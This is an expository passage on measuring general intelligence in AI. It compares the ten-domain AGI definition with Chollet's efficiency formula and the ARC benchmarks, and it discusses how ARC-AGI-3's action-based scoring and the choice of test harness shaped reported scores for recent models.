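Video games are an odd sample of the tasks people use intelligence for. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead takes its ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Each domain counts for 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

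| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

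Here one system takes every test, so a developer can't achieve breadth by training a separate network for each domain. GPT-5's scores are still very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new information, such as remembering what a user told it the day before.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets 9 points from the two domains, the same as one that scores 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed. He thinks these failures are not comparable, because a mind that cannot retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence.

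*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes a related objection to adding the scores, since strength in one domain can hide a lack of ability in another. It proposes averaging over several ways of combining the domains, some of which let strong domains make up less for weak ones. GPT-5 then gets about 24%, compared with the 58% the paper reports for a plain average.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this. They call their weights one of many possible choices and recommend reporting the whole profile, because a system with 90 points but no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. Taken literally, that comparison would mean scoring each system by its weakest domain, which would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero and hide the 30 points of progress between them. A sum therefore summarizes progress better,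 but the profile is more useful for judging what a system can be trusted to do.

The choice of domains matters as much as their weights. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains to a list of sixteen broad abilities from psychology. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities from that list because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. If those six counted equally with the ten, and GPT-5 scored zero on them, its total would fall from 57% to about 36%.

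There are no newer official scores. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave only GPT-4 and GPT-5 as examples, although OpenAI had since released stronger models.

Resources barely affect the total score. Time counts in the speed domain and in a few tests of fluent recall and conversation, but no domain measures the use of computation, energy or money. A system that used a thousand times as much hardware to give the same answers at the same pace would get the same score. Tim Tyler recommended including speed this way when he argued that efficiency belongs among the problems and not in the definition. The weakness of his proposal is that a system that fails every speed test loses at most 10 points, however slow it is. Hendrycks and colleagues mention affordability only when defining a separate concept, "Replacement AI", which performs almost all tasks better and more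 cheaply than people.

### The case for a fixed list and the case against

A fixed list lets people check and dispute a score. Researchers still use the human and random reference scores for Atari that DeepMind published with DQN, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) does, so they can compare new programs with old ones. DeepMind published Agent57's score in every game, so a reader who cares only about the hardest games can look at those scores instead of the mean.

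The weights can also be changed, which isn't possible with a verdict that a system is simply "general". Someone who agrees with Reynolds can double the weight of memory storage to 20% and shrink the others in proportion, which lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to about 51% and GPT-4's from 27% to 24%.

A fixed list also makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a system cannot pass the ten-domain test by excelling on a favourable subset, because psychologists had already settled the test's structure. The paper adds that the weighting and the adaptation of the tests to machines came later and remain matters of judgement.

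This protection works only while people stick to the list. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that Marcus had helped write the ten-domain definition, but then argued from ten different requirements he had set out in a bet.

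The main objection to a fixed list is that developers can prepare for it one entry at a time. Agent57 shows that this can happen without cheating. Earlier programs had left a handful of games unbeaten, so the researchers worked out what each kind of game required, and Agent57 beat all 57. Developers could take the same approach to the ten-domain table, where the zero for memory storage marks an obvious place to gain 10 points. Adding a good memory system would improve the product, but the higher score would not show that the system could handle an eleventh domain.

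Hendrycks and colleagues guard against a cruder kind of preparation, in which companies train on the test questions or close copies. They specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and advise examiners to reword questions or write new ones. This makes results somewhat less reproducible, because people have to grade the answers and may disagree, whereas an Atari emulator always counts points the same way. It also doesn't stop developers from preparing for the domain itself. Only kinds of tasks that the developers haven't seen can test for transfer, and they can no longer do so once they are published.

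## The ARC puzzles: learning unseen tasks at a counted cost

Developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare for each one, as DeepMind did with the Atari games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet had already argued that this is a reason to distrust skill as evidence of intelligence, since developers can produce skill by writing knowledge into a program or by giving it enormous amounts of practice. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 after practice equivalent to about 45,000 years of play. It could handle only a small fraction of the game's characters, and some players found ways to beat it repeatedly when it was open to the public for a few days.

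Chollet therefore defines intelligence by how efficiently a system gains new skills. The tasks must be new to the system and, in the words of ARC Prize, ones that its creators "did not anticipate". ARC Prize is a foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run such tests. The tests began with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that Chollet published alongside his paper.

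### One puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and the correct output, and then an input without an output. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing grid. In one of the original puzzles, five pairs each turn a 3 by 3 input into a 9 by 9 output. The test input and its answer look like this, with # for orange and a dot for black:

```
Input      Answer

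# . #      # . #   . . .   # . #
# . #      # . #   . . .   # . #
# # .      # # .   . . .   # # .

           # . #   . . .   # . #
           # . #   . . .   # . #
           # # .   . . .   # # .

           # . #   # . #   . . .
           # . #   # . #   . . .
           # # .   # # .   . . .
```

Each cell of the input corresponds to one block of the output, which holds a copy of the whole input if the cell is coloured and stays black if it isn't. A person might first guess that the rule enlarges the picture threefold, since the sizes fit. But enlarging would turn each coloured cell into a solid block, and the blocks in the demonstration outputs have gaps.

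A 9 by 9 grid in ten colours can be filled in $10^{81}$ ways, so the single correct answer is worth about 269 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. One line of code can produce that answer. The hard part is finding the line from five examples, and a designer can do much of that work in advance. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third generation of the tests, the winner of a 2020 contest on the puzzles solved about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations. A library of 100 operations allows a million sequences of three, and a computer can check every one against the examples. If the designer happened to include "copy the picture into its own coloured cells", that operation alone solves this puzzle.

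### Chollet's formula

Chollet's definition takes account of knowledge that a system already had. With slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} = \operatorname*{average}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ w_T\,\theta_T \sum_C p_C\, \frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right].$$

The scope is the set of tasks $T$ that someone has chosen to care about. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as success, and the weight $w_T$ measures how much the task matters and puts different tasks on one scale. A curriculum $C$ is a course of examples or practice that brings the system to the required skill, and $p_C$ is its probability.

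The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Here $s$ is the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and $K(s \mid x)$ is the number of bits needed to describe $s$ to someone who already has $x$.

- Priors, $P_T = 1 - K(s \mid \text{system at the start})/K(s)$, are the share of the solution that the system already contains.
- Experience, $E_{T,C}$, is the share that the curriculum supplies. Chollet adds it up step by step and compares each new piece of data with what the system knows at that moment. Data that it has already absorbed counts for nothing, and information that it failed to absorb counts again when it reappears.
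- Generalization difficulty, $G_{T,C} = K(s \mid t_C)/K(s)$, is the share of the solution that the training material leaves open. Here $t_C$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on that material.

In the 3 by 3 puzzle, every demonstration uses one colour, so "copy the picture" and "copy its outline in one colour" both fit the demonstrations. If the test grid had two colours, these rules would give different answers, and the test would have a higher generalization difficulty.

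Suppose the shortest solution to a task takes 100 bits and the demonstrations leave 30 of them undetermined, so $G$ is 0.3. Ignoring the weights, a system that already has 60 of the bits and learns the other 40 the first time it sees them scores $0.3/(0.6+0.4) = 0.3$. A system that starts with the same 60 bits but has to see the other 40 three times scores $0.3/(0.6+1.2)$, or about 0.17.

A third system has the complete solution written into it. Its priors are 1 and its experience is 0, so it scores 0.3, the same as the quick learner. By definition, any system that ends up with the 100-bit solution must have got all 100 bits from priors or experience, so the two add up to at least 1, and the formula penalises only wasted information. A lookup table with a solution to every task in the scope would therefore score as well as a perfect learner. Only the requirement that nobody anticipated the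 tasks excludes such a table, and that requirement concerns the history of the test, which is not part of the formula.

### Knowledge instead of prior optimization

Yudkowsky also considered asking how much prior cognitive optimization a result requires, instead of dividing by resources, but he did not develop the idea. Chollet puts priors in the denominator, which agrees with the later summary in which more prior design lowers the score. But he counts how much relevant knowledge a system has, while Yudkowsky's phrase suggests counting the work that produced it. A ten-character bank password counts as about 60 bits of priors for both the village idiot who overheard it and a thief who spent a month finding it. Natural selection may have needed hundreds of millions of years to give animals the ability to see separate objects, but Chollet's measure counts only the bits needed to describe that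 ability.

Counting knowledge avoids having to decide where a system's history begins, because the examiner only needs to know what the system contains when the test starts. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency a definition could include, but he bases his formula on information alone. By this standard, a solver that tries a million programs for each puzzle is as intelligent as one that finds the right program on its first try, provided both needed the same demonstrations.

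*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue in which one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. Someone who learned everything quickly and then forgot it overnight would do very well on a test of new puzzles, but few people would consider that person's intelligence complete.

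### Prices on the leaderboard

Language models did badly on ARC for five years. Models that simply predict text scored poorly however large they became, and, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, they still do. In December 2024, Chollet announced that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that generates long chains of intermediate steps, had scored 75.7% on hidden puzzles at roughly $20 per puzzle. A second run scored 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI asked ARC Prize not to publish the price of that run, but at the same price per unit of computing it would have been about $3,400 per puzzle.

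The larger run used 172 times as much computing, or about 7.4 doublings, and cut the share of unsolved puzzles by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. That is an average of about 1.6 percentage points per doubling. After OpenAI put a comparable model on sale, ARC Prize raised its cost estimate for the smaller run to $200 per puzzle, although the amount of computing had not changed.

A single percentage had become hard to interpret, and ARC Prize began to plot every system's score against its cost per task. Its *Leaderboard* calls that relationship "a key measure of efficiency". Like Yudkowsky's comparison of minds at equal resources, the plot leaves some pairs unranked, those in which one system scores higher but also costs more.

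The foundation's contests set a fixed budget instead. ARC-AGI-2, which replaced the original puzzles in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in each puzzle. People spend about 300 seconds on each one, compared with 30 for the originals. To win the grand prize, a program had to solve 85% of the puzzles on the contest's computers, with about $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each. The best team in 2025 reached 24%.

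Commercial models did better without the limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post that compares this with the $5 per puzzle, plus an attendance fee, that ARC Prize paid its human testers. GPT-5.2 was cheaper than the testers but cost about four and a half times the contest's budget per puzzle. The contest's entrants caught up in 2026. On 4 December, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85%. The best, led by the AI researcher Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% without internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

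### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

A static puzzle gives the solver all the evidence at once, so the answer doesn't show how much experience the solver needed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's contest, describes plans for interactive games that would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency in people and machines. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 with 135 games, 25 of them public. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions or stated goal.

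An action is a move that the game registers, so reasoning steps, calls to other software and discarded drafts do not count. The designers acknowledge that data, time, computing and risk are all resources, and they chose to combine them into one number, the actions a player takes on first contact with a game. This number includes both exploratory moves and moves that carry out a plan, so it stands in for the experience term in Chollet's formula.

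The score for a level compares the agent's count $a$ with a human baseline $h$:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

ARC Prize's documentation gives examples for a baseline of 10 actions. An agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The ratio is squared because a plain ratio would give 50% to an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person. An unfinished level scores zero. The formula as printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap as well, which would allow scores up to 132%, but the surrounding text and the documentation both give the cap as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which reports results from the official scoring program, gives the formula as above. An agent reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

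Later levels count for more, because they combine what the earlier ones taught. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. An invented agent shows how the score adds up:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Contribution to game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (capped) | 7.7 points |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 13.3 points |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 12.8 points |
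| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 21.3 points |
| **Game** | | | | **61.8%** |

The 30 surplus actions on the fourth level lowered this agent's score by 20 points. A second cap limits the score for the whole game to the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that fails the fifth level gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however well it plays the first four. Because level scores can exceed 100%, an agent can make up for one weaker level. If it earns 115% on each of the first four, it can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last and still get full marks.

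To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the baseline on a level. Because the levels come in order, the agent also loses every later level, and the later levels carry most of the weight. The designers call the effect on scores negligible because the stopped level could earn no more than 4%, but that is true only if an agent that is very slow on one level would also be slow on the rest.

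The same testing gave an approximate baseline. The designers ran random players on the games and aimed to keep only levels that random play solves at most once in 10,000 attempts, so completing such a level counts as at least 13.3 bits of optimization. The first level of each game is a tutorial and can be easier. Random play solves the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts, or 8.5 bits.

### From half a percent to 99.9

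At release, the best model on the official leaderboard was Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 0.40%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 0.20%. In a 2025 preview contest, a small neural network that learned which moves change the screen had scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by exploring as many moves as it could. The games were different, but the result suggests that the big models did worse than organised trial and error.

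In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for one model on the same 55 hidden games. Each came from a different harness, the software that passes the screen to the model and the model's moves to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and in it the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses the record when the game gets long.

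| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Runs with more reasoning effort also tended to cost less, presumably because a model that thinks longer before each move needs fewer moves. The best results were also among the cheapest, so there was no tradeoff between score and cost here.

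OpenAI's announcement of the model says that it "saturates" the test with 99.9%. Press reports compared this with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played in the Standard harness. The new model scored 62.7% in that harness, which is the like-for-like comparison. OpenAI had reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that retaining the reasoning and condensing the record made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol too. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

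### Where the system ends

Both harnesses ran the same network on the same games, but they differed in how much of its own thinking the network could keep. Whether 62.7% or 99.9% measures Astra's intelligence depends on whether that memory is part of the system or a resource supplied from outside. The same difficulty arose about energy in the example of the computers stranded on the moon.

The Standard harness is the better choice for comparing models with one another, since it follows Yudkowsky's fallback of holding resources equal, but it seems too strict for comparing a model with people. The human testers didn't have to forget their reasoning after each move and continue from notes. Their memories were part of the system under test, and the Provider Adapter gives Astra something similar. ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should manage even with the Standard harness, and it now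 publishes both results with labels.

Some harnesses go further and supply knowledge of the task. A team at Duke University wrote one after studying three public games. On an unseen variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concludes that the intelligence in such additions is that of the people who wrote them, much as Block attributed the intelligence of his conversation table to its programmers. Preserved reasoning is different because it supplies no strategy for any game, and Astra improved on nearly all of them with it.

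Astra has also played with a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for navigation, then others for combat and predicting patrols, and it checked its predictions against the screen. It built these tools during the game, so they are evidence of how quickly it learns. But the computer that ran them is a resource that the human testers lacked.

### What the action count leaves out

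ARC-AGI-3 does not score computation, so an agent can search through a billion possible futures between two moves without losing a point. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* notes that people and machines are therefore not on the same scale. AIXI would also benefit, since it could compute forever before its first move. The test would still not be trivial for AIXI, because it would have to press keys to discover the hidden rules.

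The leaderboard shows cost separately, and the comparison with humans depends heavily on which costs are counted. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they attempted about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. It also calculates that a human brain, running on 20 watts, uses 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. Astra's run therefore cost about 27 times as much as the testers' pay and about 500,000 times as much as the brain's electricity. ARC Prize considers energy the closer analogy to what an AI uses, but the price of an AI run also covers chips, buildings and profit. An even comparison would need either the cost of Astra's electricity alone or the cost of raising and feeding the testers.

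Contest entrants face a limit on computing resources instead of a price. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) contrasts the contest, where a program has nine hours on one graphics processor and no internet, with unlimited runs of commercial models on the public games. The results are hardly comparable, because the public games are easier and their solutions are available. One entrant found that performance on the public games poorly predicted the contest score.

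The dollar figures in the table cover running Astra but not training it. The action count also leaves out training, so neither measure accounts for any knowledge of games Astra acquired that way. Chollet's formula would lower Astra's score for that knowledge, which it treats as priors, but nobody can calculate the priors term for a large network.

### Training for the family

Hidden puzzles stop a developer from storing the answers, but a developer who knows what the puzzles look like can ask a model to invent similar ones and solve them, check the solutions by program, and train on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* says this can produce millions of tasks, including so many similar to the hidden ones that the model hardly has to adapt. The designers believe this happened with the first two generations of ARC, whether deliberately or not. Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think,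 given a grid of plain numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colour.

This is convincing evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but weaker evidence that its score was inflated, because the original puzzles had been online since 2019 and a model could learn the colours from ordinary web pages without special training.

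ARC-AGI-3 is better protected. Its designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, and they check that each game is new. They test whether one program could play two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This applies the idea of separating domains by program length, but the threshold is lenient. If each game needs 1,000 lines, the pair fails only when a program of 1,000 lines or fewer plays both, so two games that share 900 lines would pass as distinct.

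In its account of Astra, ARC Prize does not say what OpenAI trained it on. The format had been public for months by September, so Astra may have practised on similar games. Its results are still more informative than a list of solved games would be, because each hidden game has its own rules, and Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### A human yardstick

The games use only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the understanding of objects, simple geometry, basic physics and other agents that people acquire early without schooling. The designers exclude letters, numbers and familiar symbols. Chollet wants everyone to start from the same priors, but humans already have these. A person sees a picture of shapes, while a language model may receive 4,096 numbers for each screen. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes results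 on the games mainly to perception, not planning. The designers disagree, pointing out that Opus 4.6 could play well through the same interface once someone gave it a strategy.

The LessWrong user momom2 complains more harshly, in *momom2's shortform*, that the scoring guarantees high human scores, punishes anything below them and hides anything above. The figures support some of this. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. Its table for the 25 public games adds up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, about 42%. The baseline for each level is the median among those who finished it, so people who got stuck do not lower the standard. A typical member of the public would score far below 100%.

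The standard was originally even higher, because the baseline was the second-best player. ARC Prize replaced it with the median on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could ruin an otherwise excellent run. The same update raised the cap from 100% to 115%. Together the two changes added about half a percentage point to scores, too little to explain Astra's results.

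The cap hides the extent of superhuman play. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average. A level finished with that reduction would score about 430% without the cap but scores 115% with it. An agent that used half as many actions as Astra would get the same score. *VISTA* therefore also reports the total number of actions.

### Transfer without a fixed list

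Any test needs a list of particular tasks, but the list can be kept from the developers of the system being tested. The Duke harness shows how to measure transfer directly. Its developers prepared it on three games, and the examiners then tested it on others. The difference in performance between the prepared and unprepared games estimates how far the work carried over. In this case, transfer ranged from almost complete to none.

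If tasks are generated at random, as Legg and Veness did with short programs, nobody has to keep them secret. But a developer can run the same generator and train on its output. Games by human designers are harder to imitate, though the score then depends on what one studio can think of within a 64 by 64 grid. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and says it is not claiming that Astra is a general AI.

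Each test also becomes less useful as systems learn to solve it. The original puzzles stayed hard for about five years, until o3, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months. The safest approach is to write the tasks after the system is finished, but people can write only so many good games, and the designers found that thinking of new ones was often harder than building them. They tested 414 candidates on 486 people and kept 135.

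For its next tests, ARC Prize is considering testing whether AI systems can improve themselves and produce open-ended innovations. A problem that nobody has solved would be new even to its examiners, and there would be no human action count to compare with the AI's.
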